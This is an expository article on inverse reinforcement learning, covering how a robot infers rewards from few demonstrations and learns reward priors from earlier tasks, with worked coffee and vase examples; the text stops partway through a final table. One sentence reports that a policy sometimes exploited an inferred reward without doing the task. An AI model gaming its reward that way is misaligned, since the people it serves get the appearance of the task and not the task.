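# Learning a reward prior from earlier tasks and acting on it when the true reward is unknown

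## The problem of inferring a reward from little evidence

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program, learns to act by trying to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function sets the reward for each action in each situation. Engineers usually write this function by hand, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write it well, so researchers have looked for ways for the agent to infer it from what people do. However, a handful of examples are consistent with many reward functions. A reward prior, which is a belief about which reward functions are likely in a new task before any evidence from that task is available, can make up for some of the missing evidence. One way to get such a prior is to learn it from earlier, related tasks.

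### States, actions and returns

Suppose a robot has to carry a cup of coffee from the kitchen door to a table, across a floor divided into squares. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here is the square the robot is on. An *action* is a step to a neighbouring square. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, or gives each available action a probability. The reward function r(s, a) gives a number for taking action a in state s. In this example, the reward is −1 for every step, to favour short routes, and a further −2 for every step onto the rug, which coffee could stain.

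Two routes lead to the table. The straight one takes four steps, two of them onto the rug. The other goes round the rug and takes six steps, four of them onto squares beside the wall. The *return* of a path is the sum of the rewards along it: −8 for the straight path and −6 for the path round, so a robot with this reward function goes round. (Researchers often multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that they count for less. Here γ is 1 and drops out.)

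In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a robot watches a person carry coffee and has to infer the true reward, the reward function that captures what the person wants in that task. It learns from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions by someone pursuing the true reward. With enough data, this works at scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps project that estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. A household robot, however, may have only one or two demonstrations.

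### Why a few demonstrations leave the reward open

Suppose the person walks around the rug. The same path could result from wanting to spare the rug, from liking to stay near the wall, or from habit, without caring about either.

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) used the term "degeneracy" for the existence of a large set of reward functions under which the observed policy is optimal. The set includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every path equally good. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number leaves the best behaviour unchanged, and that the same policy can be optimal under two really different rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that watching for longer does not resolve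 the ambiguity, since the reward stays undetermined even for an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. If we give every square an arbitrary number h and add h(next square) − h(current square) to the reward for each step, the additions along a path cancel to leave only h(table) − h(door). This is the same for both routes, so the choice between them does not change. Rawat and Rust describe the general case, in which rewards that differ only by such a term produce identical behaviour in the environment where the demonstrations took place, but can produce different behaviour in an environment where actions have different effects. For example, if someone waxes the floor so that a step sometimes slides the robot two squares, terms calculated for the old floor no longer cancel.

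The rug and the wall are a worse case because the two explanations lead to different behavior once someone moves the furniture. If someone pushes the rug against the wall, a robot that has inferred "spare the rug" walks across the bare floor, while a robot that has inferred "stay near the wall" carries the coffee over the rug. Robotics researchers build tests around similar scenes. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) uses a laptop that the robot should avoid, next to a cup that it need not avoid. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) starts from a related problem. When demonstrations are inconsistent about how close to pass to a laptop, the robot cannot tell whether closeness does not matter or whether the demonstrations failed to convey that it does.

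How much this ambiguity matters depends on how the inferred reward will be used. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that an agent that only needs a good policy can use any reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm that may never recover the expert's reward but still performs nearly as well as the expert under that reward. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the new situation differs from the demonstrated one in a way that gives the candidate rewards different optimal policies.

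One remedy is more varied evidence. A single demonstration with the rug against the wall would help considerably in distinguishing the effect of the rug from that of the wall. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) cites results that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. Its own method, which chooses the environments in which to request demonstrations, needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods. But sufficiently diverse demonstrations are costly and hard to collect, a common complaint repeated in *Masked IRL* (2025). The other remedy is to assume more. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), researchers commonly add constraints until only one reward function fits the data.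 A prior is a weaker assumption that makes some reward functions more probable than others without necessarily ruling any out.

### The maximum-entropy model

To weigh candidates against each other, the agent needs to know how probable the observed path would be if a given reward were the true one. People are not perfectly consistent, so "they take the best path" is too strict. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the model that most of the later work builds on:

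p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

Here τ is a path, R(τ) is its return, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal returns are equally probable, and probability grows exponentially with return. The distribution is named for having the highest entropy among all distributions over paths that match the demonstrations on average, which means it adds no further assumptions.

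Suppose the two routes are the only possible paths. Under the rug reward, exp(−6) is about 0.00248 and exp(−8) is about 0.00034, so Z is about 0.00281. Dividing by Z gives the path round a probability of 88% and the straight path 12%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the returns, which is 2.

A wall reward gives −1 for every step and another +1 for every step onto a square beside the wall. The straight path then has a return of −4 and the path round has a return of −2. The difference is again 2, so the probability that the person goes round is again 88%. Seeing them go round is therefore not evidence for either reward over the other.

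Doubling all the numbers in the rug reward would raise the 88% to 98%. In this model, the scale of the rewards therefore represents how reliably the person picks the better path, and doesn't affect which path is best.

The model describes real behaviour tolerably well. Ziebart and colleagues fitted it to some of the trips of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers and used it to predict the routes of 7,403 other trips. The predicted routes overlapped with the real ones for 78.8% of the distance, against 72.4% for a model that picks the fastest route. The simple formula is correct only where each action's outcome is certain. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a large loss. Adding the probabilities to the formula in the obvious way treats the lucky outcome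 as something the agent could choose for a small penalty, so the gamble can look better than the safe path. A variant, maximum causal entropy IRL, removes the error.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The probability of the demonstrations under a candidate reward is that reward's *likelihood*. The *prior* is the agent's belief about the candidates before it sees the demonstrations, and the *posterior* is its belief afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

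P(r | D) = P(D | r) × P(r) / P(D)

Each candidate's posterior probability is its prior probability times its likelihood, rescaled so that the posteriors add up to 1. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) brought this approach into IRL in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* because a typical problem contains too little information for a single answer. They compute the likelihood from the person's actions one at a time instead of from whole paths, but combine it with the prior in the same way.

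Suppose the robot considers three candidate rewards: the rug reward, the wall reward, and a reward of zero everywhere, which stands in for habit. It sees the person go round once.

| Candidate | Likelihood | Posterior, equal priors | Posterior, priors of 80%, 10% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rug reward | 88% | 39% | 84% |
| Wall reward | 88% | 39% | 10% |
| Zero reward | 50% | 22% | 6% |

The demonstration counts against the zero reward and does nothing to separate the rug from the wall. In the last column the rug reward comes out eight times as probable as the wall reward only because it went in that way. Five identical demonstrations would not help. With equal priors they would push the zero reward down to about 3% and leave the other two tied at just under 49%. (A person of fixed habit would of course also produce five identical paths. The model has no real place for habit, and the zero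 reward, which makes both paths equally probable every time, is a poor substitute.)

### Where a prior can come from

An engineer can build in a prior by choosing features. Much of the early work writes the reward as a weighted sum of a few measured quantities, such as the number of steps and the number of rug squares, and infers only the weights. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019) observe in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that hand-made features amount to a strong prior. Anything the engineer leaves out has a prior probability of zero. Without a feature for the wall, the same demonstration would give the rug reward a probability of 64% and the zero reward 36%, and no amount of evidence could raise the probability of the wall reward above zero.

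Another option is to assume as little as possible. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior, which makes every reward between some minimum and maximum equally likely in each state. When a little more is known, they suggest a prior concentrated near zero for problems where most states have little reward, and one with peaks at the two extremes for problems with a few goals. An algorithm without an explicit prior can still imply one. They prove that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's original algorithm returns the most probable reward under a particular prior concentrated near zero.

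The agent can also learn the prior from earlier tasks. Xu and colleagues give the example of a robot navigating a home. Its goal changes from task to task, but it should always avoid obstacles and keep a reasonable distance from people, without needing a new demonstration of this each time. The earlier tasks, each with its own demonstrations, are the *meta-training tasks*. The new tasks, which researchers use to test the prior, are the *meta-test tasks*, and the two sets do not overlap. Some methods, such as hierarchical models, learn the prior as an explicit distribution, while others store it as a starting point for further learning.

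All of this assumes that old and new tasks are drawn from a single population, called the *task distribution* and written p(T). Xu and colleagues make this assumption and call it standard. In the coffee example, the 80% might come from a hundred earlier homes, in eighty of which people were sparing the rug. If the next home belongs to someone who steadies themselves against the wall, and such homes were rare in the sample or missing from it, the robot starts with odds of at least eight to one against the truth. Watching the person walk round the rug all week would not change those odds.

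### Two uses of a prior

A prior can help an agent reach a best guess sooner. The agent combines the prior with a few demonstrations, keeps the most probable reward function and acts as if it were true. This single reward function is a *point estimate*, which doesn't include how uncertain the guess is. Choi and Kim (2011) take this approach in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* ("MAP" stands for maximum a posteriori, the peak of the posterior) and show that most earlier IRL algorithms can also be seen as MAP estimation. MandRIL, a method by Xu and colleagues, also produces a point estimate. It learns initial settings for a neural network from which a few small corrections should lead to the new task's reward. Xu and colleagues interpret the result as roughly a MAP estimate and leave fuller Bayesian treatments to future work.

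The other use is to act sensibly while the true reward is still uncertain. Suppose the evidence so far gives the wall reward a probability of 55% and the rug reward 45%, and someone has pushed the rug against the wall. A robot with a point estimate uses only the wall reward and carries the coffee along the wall, over the rug. That path has a return of −2 if the wall reward is right and −10 if the rug reward is right, so its probability-weighted average is −5.6. The straight path now crosses bare floor and has a return of −4 either way. A robot that weighs both rewards therefore goes straight, even though it assigns the wall reward a higher probability. It might also ask the person about the reward. Asking can be part of the best policy in an assistance game, a model in which a person and an agent share one reward function that only the person knows at the start.

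Keeping the whole distribution takes more computation. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that Bayesian IRL had worked only in fairly simple environments, while maximum-entropy methods that return a single answer had scaled to much larger ones. But a point estimate misleads most when the posterior has several separate peaks, which Ramachandran and Amir consider typical in IRL.

### What theory, simulations and studies with people can show

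Villin and colleagues prove that the loss from acting on their inferred reward shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds of demonstrations, however many environments there are to choose from. The main proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the demonstrator follows a maximum-entropy policy whose degree of randomness is known. A proof cannot establish whether people in kitchens meet these assumptions.

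In a simulation, the experimenter sets the true reward and hides it from the agent, and so can measure exactly how much the agent loses by its mistakes. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) recommend measuring the difference in value between the expert's policy and the learned one, both calculated under the true reward, and note that this requires knowing that reward. A weakness of simulations is that the demonstrators are usually programs that follow the same model the agent uses to interpret them. The experimenter also picks the task distribution, so the assumption about old and new tasks holds by construction unless someone deliberately breaks it.

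Studies with people can test whether real demonstrations fit the assumed likelihood, whether one person's preferences help to predict another's, and whether people find the agent's behaviour useful. *Robots That Know What to Ask*, for instance, found that users gave more informative corrections when the robot named the features it was uncertain about. But nobody can write down a participant's true reward, so researchers have to judge the inferred reward indirectly, by the participant's later choices, ratings or answers.

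## How earlier tasks yield a prior over rewards

A robot that has worked in several homes can estimate how often people care about a particular thing and start from that estimate in the next home. Statisticians usually do this with a *hierarchical model*, which puts a probability distribution over possible priors. The model needs this because a few earlier tasks give only a rough idea of the task distribution.

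### The three levels

Suppose a robot carries boxes through rooms with vases on the floor. In some homes the true reward includes a penalty for breaking a vase. In others, where the vases are plastic, say, it doesn't. The model describes how demonstrations in these homes come about, from the top level down:

φ ~ H

r_m ~ P(r | φ)

D_m ~ P(D | r_m)

The sign ~ means "drawn from". The quantity φ describes the task distribution, and here it is the share of homes in which vases matter. The robot does not know φ, so it holds a belief H about it, called the *hyperprior*, which is a prior over priors. Given φ, each home m gets its own reward r_m, which penalises broken vases with probability φ. Given that reward, the person in the home produces the demonstrations D_m according to a likelihood such as the maximum-entropy model. The robot infers in the opposite direction, using demonstrations in earlier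 homes as evidence about the rewards there, and those rewards as evidence about φ. Its updated belief about φ then gives the prior for the next home.

The Beta distribution is a convenient hyperprior for a share because updating it only requires counting. Beta(1,1) spreads belief evenly over every share from 0 to 1. Each home where vases mattered adds 1 to the first number, and each home where they did not adds 1 to the second. Suppose the robot learned what people wanted in ten earlier homes, and vases mattered in nine. Starting from Beta(1,1), its belief about φ becomes Beta(10,2), which has a mean of 10/12. So in a new home, before the robot has seen anything there, the probability that vases matter is about 0.83.

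Now the person in the new home makes a detour round a vase. Someone who cares about vases does this with probability 0.9, and someone who doesn't care still does it with probability 0.3, perhaps because there is more room on that side. Bayes' rule raises the probability that this person cares about vases from 0.83 to about 0.94. A robot with no experience of earlier homes would start from a prior of 0.5 and reach only 0.75 after the same detour.

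The estimate is still rough, since under Beta(10,2) φ lies between 0.59 and 0.98 with 95% probability. This spread doesn't affect the calculation for a single new home, which uses only the mean, but it does affect how fast the robot learns. If vases turn out not to matter in the eleventh home, the estimate for the twelfth drops from 0.83 to 0.77. After 1,000 earlier homes with the same proportion of exceptions, one more exception would lower the estimate by only about 0.001.

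### Fitting one prior or keeping a distribution over priors

A shortcut called *empirical Bayes* picks the single value of φ that makes the earlier data most probable and then treats it as known. Full hierarchical Bayes averages over all values of φ, weighted by how probable they are given the data:

Hierarchical: P(r | all data) = ∫ P(r | D_new, φ) P(φ | all data) dφ

Empirical: P(r | all data) ≈ P(r | D_new, φ̂)

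With nine homes out of ten, the fitted value φ̂ is 0.9, and the detour raises the probability that vases matter to 0.96, compared with 0.94 under the hierarchical calculation. The difference is small, but this example assumes that the robot could find out what people in the earlier homes wanted. Suppose instead that it saw only one path in each home, and nine of the ten were detours. If a share φ of people care about vases, the probability of a detour is 0.9φ + 0.3(1 − φ), which equals the observed rate of nine in ten only when φ is 1. Empirical Bayes therefore sets φ̂ to 1, meaning that vases matter in every home. If the robot keeps this prior fixed, it will stay certain that vases matter even if a person walks carelessly past them every day. With the same data and an even hyperprior, the hierarchical calculation gives a probability of 0.81 that vases matter in the new home, and a single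 straight path there would lower it to 0.38.

Scott and Berger (2010), in *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem*, found the same collapse when choosing which variables to include in a regression, where each variable belongs in the model with the same unknown probability. They show that fitting this probability gives complete certainty to the model with every variable, or to the model with none, whenever that model fits best, even if the next-best model fits almost as well. They also prove that the two approaches can disagree even when the fitted probability converges on the true one.

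Statisticians have long disputed empirical Bayes. Dennis Lindley reportedly said that an empirical Bayesian was the only thing worse than a frequentist. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) explain the objection in *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes*. The method uses the same data twice, once to choose the prior and again to compute the posterior, so it leaves out the uncertainty about the prior and gives ranges of plausible values that are too narrow. They do accept I. J. Good's milder view that empirical Bayes approximates the full Bayesian calculation. The approximation is good with many groups and modest variation within each, but can be bad with few groups and a lot of variation.

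Others defend the shortcut on similar grounds. Rizzelli, Rousseau and Petrone (2024), in *Empirical Bayes in Bayesian learning*, prove that for a broad class of models the posterior it produces approximates a genuine Bayesian posterior. When the fitted prior has not collapsed, this posterior is also close to the one that the most informative prior in the chosen class would have given. *Asymptotic behaviour of the empirical Bayes posteriors associated to maximum marginal likelihood* (2015) finds that the empirical and hierarchical posteriors concentrate at the same rate as data accumulate. However, these results apply to large amounts of data, and a robot with one path from each of ten homes has very little.

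Polson and colleagues add that the full treatment takes almost no effort with modern computing. This seems too optimistic for IRL. Calculating one likelihood requires solving a planning problem to work out how someone with the candidate reward would behave, and the full treatment needs many likelihoods. For this reason, many later methods keep a single fitted object. MandRIL, for example, stores its prior as a starting point for gradient descent.

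### A joint prior over rewards and policies

*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) uses the full hierarchical approach. It extends the single-task method from *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011). The tasks can be one person pursuing different goals or different people doing the same job with different preferences, and the mathematics is the same in both cases.

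Their first model has a prior over rewards and a prior over how people turn rewards into behaviour. The demonstrator follows a *softmax* policy:

π(a | s) = exp(c Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(c Q*(s, a′))

Q*(s, a) is the demonstrator's expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over all actions a′ available in that state. The number c measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. In the maximum-entropy model, this reliability depended on the scale of the rewards. Each task has its own c, drawn from a Gamma distribution (a distribution over positive numbers). The hyperprior also covers this distribution's parameters, so the agent learns from earlier tasks how reliable demonstrators tend to be.

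The prior over rewards is a *Dirichlet* distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two options. It divides a total reward of 1 among the states. Fixing the total removes an ambiguity from the softmax formula, where doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling c, so a large c can only mean that the demonstrator is careful. The drawback is that no state can have a negative reward, so a broken vase can be marked as worse than an intact one only by giving it a smaller share.

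The simplest algorithm for this model consists of guessing and weighting. It repeats these steps K times:

1. Draw a complete prior from the hyperprior, meaning one distribution over rewards and one over c.
2. Draw a reward and a value of c from that prior for each task.
3. Compute the softmax policy that follows from each draw, and the probability that this policy gives to the actions the demonstrator took in that task.
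4. Multiply the probabilities for all the tasks together to get the weight of the whole draw.

After the algorithm rescales the weights to add up to 1, the weighted priors approximate the posterior over priors. The algorithm estimates each task's reward as the weighted average of the rewards drawn for that task.

Because of the multiplication, a draw gets a high weight only if it suits every task. If one draw in ten suits any given task, only about one in ten billion suits all of ten tasks. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf therefore also use a *Metropolis–Hastings* sampler, which keeps a current guess, proposes a new one, and accepts or rejects it depending on how well the two fit the data. This sampler can spend more of its time near good guesses.

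### A prior on how good the demonstrator is

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf call the softmax formula awkward and hard to justify. People don't choose actions by exponentiating values, and it is difficult to say in advance what c should be. Their second model starts instead from how far from optimal a demonstrator is likely to be, which is easier to specify.

The method first infers the demonstrator's policy from the recorded actions, without reference to rewards, and draws K sample policies from the posterior over policies. It then computes a loss for each sample policy and each candidate reward, which is the most that someone could lose, from any starting state, by following that policy instead of the best one for that reward. A policy is ε-optimal for a reward if the loss is less than ε. The researcher supplies a prior over ε, for example an exponential distribution, under which small losses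 are more probable than large ones. In the simplest version, all rewards for which the policy is ε-optimal are equally probable for a given ε.

Suppose a sample policy goes round the vases. It loses nothing if vases matter, but its extra steps lose 2 points of return if they don't. Under an exponential prior with rate 1, ε has an 86% probability of being below 2, in which case only the reward that penalises broken vases qualifies. In the remaining 14% of cases, both rewards qualify and share the probability equally, so the probability that vases matter is 93%. The algorithm repeats this for every sample policy and averages the results.

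For this model they also prove a bound on the error that comes from using only K samples. If there is a finite set of candidate rewards and each reward lies between 0 and 1, the expected error in the estimated value of any state is at most

(2 + ½√(ln K)) / ((1 − γ)√K)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.95, the value of a state can be as high as 20. The bound is about 6.1 for 100 samples and about 0.7 for 10,000. Halving it takes roughly four times as many samples. With minor changes it holds for several tasks as well as for one, but it does not directly cover an infinite set of rewards. It also says nothing about errors in the model itself. A robot with the wrong prior over ε will compute the wrong answer very precisely.

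### What the multi-task prior gained in simulation

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf first tested the models on a "chain" of five states, with a discount factor γ of 0.95. The demonstrator was still learning and took a random exploratory action 1% of the time. Averaged over 1,000 runs, Metropolis–Hastings sampling did slightly better than simple guessing and weighting. In another experiment, they kept the number of demonstrations at ten and used one, two, five or ten tasks. The multi-task prior's advantage over imitating the demonstrator grew with the number of tasks.

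Even when the demonstrations were long enough for the imitator to do rather well, the model based on the demonstrator's optimality was consistently better. The softmax model with simple sampling, by contrast, improved only slowly as the demonstrations got longer, because a blind guess is less likely to fit more data. The optimality model avoids this problem because it draws its policies from a posterior that already takes the demonstrations into account.

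The second experiment used randomly generated environments, with one 50-step demonstration per task from a softmax demonstrator with c between 2 and 8. Results were averaged over 100 runs. The multi-task method was compared with Ng and Russell's linear programming method, Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL, and Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's single-task method, which here treated all the demonstrations as evidence for one shared reward. With 20 tasks, even this single-task method found better policies than the demonstrator's own, because the model treats some of the demonstrator's actions as errors and doesn't copy them. The multi-task method did better still. Its lead grew with the number of tasks, because its estimate of the task distribution improved while the single-task method slowly got worse by averaging over a growing number of different rewards.

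This is decent evidence that the hierarchy works as intended when its assumptions hold. The algorithm assumes that tasks come from a hierarchical model with Dirichlet rewards and that demonstrators are softmax agents. Both were true here, so it would have been surprising if the algorithm had done worse than the alternatives.

### Priors that sort demonstrations into types

In the Dirichlet model, each task has its own reward, and the tasks share only the prior. But real people may fall into a few types, such as those who care about vases and those who care about noise. If so, the agent can use a *mixture model* to pool all the demonstrations from one type and learn that type's reward much better than it could from any single person. An earlier method by Babeş-Vroman and colleagues clustered demonstrations this way, but it needed the number of types as an input. Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues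 (2025), in *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making*, list the number of mixture components among the things that are hard to choose with few observations.

A *Dirichlet process* leaves the number of reward types open. Gershman and Blei (2011), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models*, explain it with the usual analogy of a Chinese restaurant with infinitely many tables, where customers stand for demonstrations and tables for types of reward. Each new customer joins an occupied table with probability proportional to the number of people already there, or an empty one with probability proportional to a constant α. The expected number of types grows with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations. With α at 1, it is about five for 100 demonstrations and about seven for 1,000. The order in which the demonstrations arrive does not affect the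 probability of a grouping.

Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (2012), combined this process with Bayesian IRL. After M earlier demonstrations, sorted into types with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, the prior for a new demonstration is:

P(r) = α/(α + M) × P₀(r) + Σ n_k/(α + M) × δ(r − r_k)

Here n_k is the number of demonstrations of type k, and δ(r − r_k) puts all of type k's probability on its reward, r_k. P₀ is a broad prior over all possible rewards, for a person who fits none of the types. In the vase example, with nine homes of the first type, one of the second and α = 1, a new home has a 9/11 (82%) probability of being the first type and a 1/11 (9%) probability of being the second. The remaining 9% is the probability that its reward is one the robot hasn't seen before. Beta(10,2) gave a similar figure for vases, 83%, but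 allowed only two types.

The algorithm alternates between two steps. In the first, it proposes a type for each demonstration in turn by the restaurant rule, drawing a reward from P₀ if the type is new. It accepts the proposal with a probability that depends on how well the proposed reward explains the demonstration, compared with the current one. In the second, it adjusts the reward of each type towards a better fit, adds random noise, and again accepts or rejects the change. It never solves a complete IRL problem, and in the reported tests it converged much faster than the older clustering method, which solves several in every round.

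In a simulated highway with three driving styles and three demonstrations of each, Choi and Kim measured how much return, under the true reward, was lost by acting on the inferred reward. The loss was about 0.35 on average with their method and 0.52 when every demonstration was treated separately. The older clustering method lost 0.89 when allowed up to six styles. When limited to three, the correct number, it lost 4.53 because it often got stuck in a poor grouping. For new demonstrations by one of the drivers, the loss was 0.30 to 0.32 with the learned prior and 0.41 without it. The driver in this test always had one of the three known styles, so the test measures how well the method recognises a familiar style and doesn't cover the part of the prior reserved for new ones.

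In a test on the game *Mario Bros*, the method sorted three demonstrations of each of four playing styles into five types. It grouped one game by the player who liked coins with the expert's games. It also split the games of the player who liked killing enemies into two types, although both had a positive reward for killing enemies and a negative one for coins. On an 8 × 8 grid with only a few demonstrations per agent, sorting them into types brought no clear benefit because there was too little data to sort them well.

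The method computes a posterior over groupings and rewards, but for a new demonstration it returns only the average reward under that posterior. To compute this average quickly, Choi and Kim also replace the broad prior P₀ with a single best guess from the new demonstration alone. Because the average is a point estimate, it does not show whether the posterior was mostly concentrated on one type or split between two very different ones.

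Later work mostly changed the likelihood or the computation. *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (2017) and *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) both combine maximum-entropy IRL with clustering that doesn't fix the number of clusters in advance. According to the 2017 paper, the clustering can, in the worst case, produce nearly as many types as there are demonstrations, and each type needs its own planning problem. To save time, its method updates the rewards by only a step or so between rounds of clustering. According to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), most methods for several reward functions still handle only discrete states and don't extend to large continuous ones. They therefore can't be used in much of robotics, where states are continuous.

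### Splitting the work between processors

Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, tried to speed up Choi and Kim's approach by spreading it over several processors. They used a *Gibbs sampler*, which updates one unknown at a time while holding the others fixed. In their scheme, the type of one demonstration does not depend on the types of the others, given the rewards, so each processor can run one round of sampling on its own share of the demonstrations. The program then merges the results and starts the next round.

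They used a 10 × 10 grid of coloured objects and 20 demonstrations, half from agents that liked red and avoided blue, and half from agents with the opposite taste. The ordinary version on one processor sorted all 20 correctly after 500 rounds, in 134 seconds. Shorter runs of 100 rounds on more processors gave these results:

| Processors | Time (seconds) | Agreement with the true grouping |
|---|---|---|
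| 1 | 41.2 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 14.9 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 9.7 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 8.6 | 0.14 |
| 16 | 10.3 | 0.04 |

An agreement of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Eight processors were 4.79 times as fast as one, but their grouping was nearly worthless, so for now only the speedup from two processors is useful. The grouping fails because each processor adjusts the rewards slightly differently, and the program merges two types only if their rewards agree to within a millionth. With 16 processors it ended up with 16 to 18 types instead of two, though the rewards stayed about as accurate as before. Katupilla and Lakshminath suggest letting one process update all the rewards and send them to the others, which sounds reasonable, but they have not tried it.

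The sampler also has to run for many rounds. With two true types, it found the correct number only in the longer run. After 300 rounds, it gave three types for every α from 1 to 5, and four for α = 7 and 10.

Adding a third kind of agent, which liked black objects, lowered agreement with the true grouping to 0.58, and more computing is unlikely to fix this. The grid happened to contain no blue objects, so the agents that liked blue could only avoid red, and their paths looked much like those of the agents that liked black. On another grid, with all three colours, agreement was 0.48. Katupilla and Lakshminath write that the sampler found the right number of types in every run, but this does not fit their description of the second grid, where it found three types for a while and then kept merging two of them.

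The same thing can happen to any prior learned from demonstrations. If the way round the rug ran along the wall in every earlier home, the robot could not learn from people's paths the ratio of those who were trying to protect the rug to those who liked walking near the wall, however many homes it had seen. It would enter the next home with the ratio its hyperprior implied at the start.

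## How an agent should act when it has only a prior

After ten earlier homes, the box-carrying robot enters a new one believing with probability 0.83 that vases matter there. Its next step should depend on whether it will get more evidence. If it won't, it can plan with the average of its distribution over rewards and lose no expected reward. If the person may still reveal what they want, waiting or asking can be better than acting at once.

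### Acting on the mean reward

Suppose a shortcut gains 2 points by saving time but breaks a vase, which loses 3 points if vases matter. The long way round scores 0. If vases matter with probability p, the shortcut is worth 2 − 3p on average. A robot with no experience of other homes starts from p = 0.5, values the shortcut at 0.5 and takes it. A robot whose prior is p = 0.83 values it at about −0.5 and goes the long way round. The two routes are equally good at p = 2/3.

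Ramachandran and Amir proved that this kind of averaging also works for policies with many steps. Take a policy π and a starting state s. Following π leads to a certain expected number of visits to each state, with later visits discounted. If w(s, π) lists these numbers and R lists the reward in each state, the expected return is

V^π(s, R) = w(s, π) · R

where the dot means multiplying each number of visits by the reward in that state and adding up the results. The visits depend on the policy and on how the environment works, but not on the reward. Averaging over all the candidate rewards therefore gives

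E[V^π(s, R)] = w(s, π) · E[R]

so the policy with the highest average return is the optimal policy for the mean reward, E[R]. An agent that will learn nothing more can plan for this one reward function as if it were certain.

The same policy also minimises the expected loss compared with someone who knows the true reward, because that person's return doesn't depend on what the agent does. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the result in this form. Ramachandran and Amir state it for a family of ways to combine the losses from different starting states, but their argument works only for the sum, because the others are not linear.

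The mean reward is a point estimate, but it can lead to different choices from the most probable reward, as with the coffee and the rug. The difference matters most when the stakes are high. If the vase is an heirloom with a penalty of 30 points, and p is only 0.2, a robot using a MAP estimate takes the shortcut even though its expected value is −4.

An agent can also learn to predict the mean reward directly. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a neural network on earlier tasks with known rewards. Given some demonstrations and a state, the network predicts the reward in that state. Training minimises the squared error, which is smallest in expectation when the prediction is the mean. They prove that with unlimited data the network's output converges to the posterior mean reward, and that acting on it earns the highest expected return the demonstrations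 allow. The prior is implicit in the choice of training tasks. The proof assumes that the network can represent the mean, that training finds the best settings, and that people in new tasks behave like people in the old ones.

In one simulation, a robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal. The demonstrations were only gestures, in which the arm reached towards the goal without picking anything up. After training on 1,280 tasks, the method inferred rewards that led to policies closing 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% with the true reward. Ordinary imitation methods made no progress. When the training data left out states that the new policy went on to visit, the method sometimes inferred a reward that the policy could exploit without doing the task.

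### The scale of the candidate rewards

Multiplying one candidate reward function by a positive constant can change the best policy under the mean reward, although multiplying the mean itself can't. The shortcut is worth −1 if vases matter and 2 if they don't. Tripling the second reward function doesn't change the optimal behaviour under that function, but it makes the shortcut worth 6 if vases don't matter. The shortcut's average value at p = 0.83 then rises from −0.5 to about 0.17, so the robot breaks the vase.

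So to choose, the robot needs a common unit for the two rewards as well as a probability that vases matter. The vase example has such a unit, because the time saved is worth 2 points in every home. Demonstrations alone may not provide one. In the maximum-entropy model, the reward's scale reflects how reliably the person acts, so the average would give a careful person's wishes more weight than a careless person's. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf put every candidate reward in the same unit by fixing its total at 1, but that unit is a convention and doesn't measure how much different people care.

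### What further evidence is worth

Suppose the person is at home and will truthfully say whether vases matter. The robot can then take the shortcut when they don't and avoid it when they do, which is worth 2(1 − p) on average. At p = 0.5 this is 1, compared with 0.5 without the answer, so the answer adds 0.5. The robot might instead get an answer that is wrong one time in five, or watch the person walk past a vase once. As before, people who care about vases make a detour 90% of the time, and others 30%. The table gives the value of each kind of evidence, assuming that the prior is right.

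| Earlier homes | Prior probability that vases matter | Truthful answer | Answer wrong one time in five | Watching the person once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
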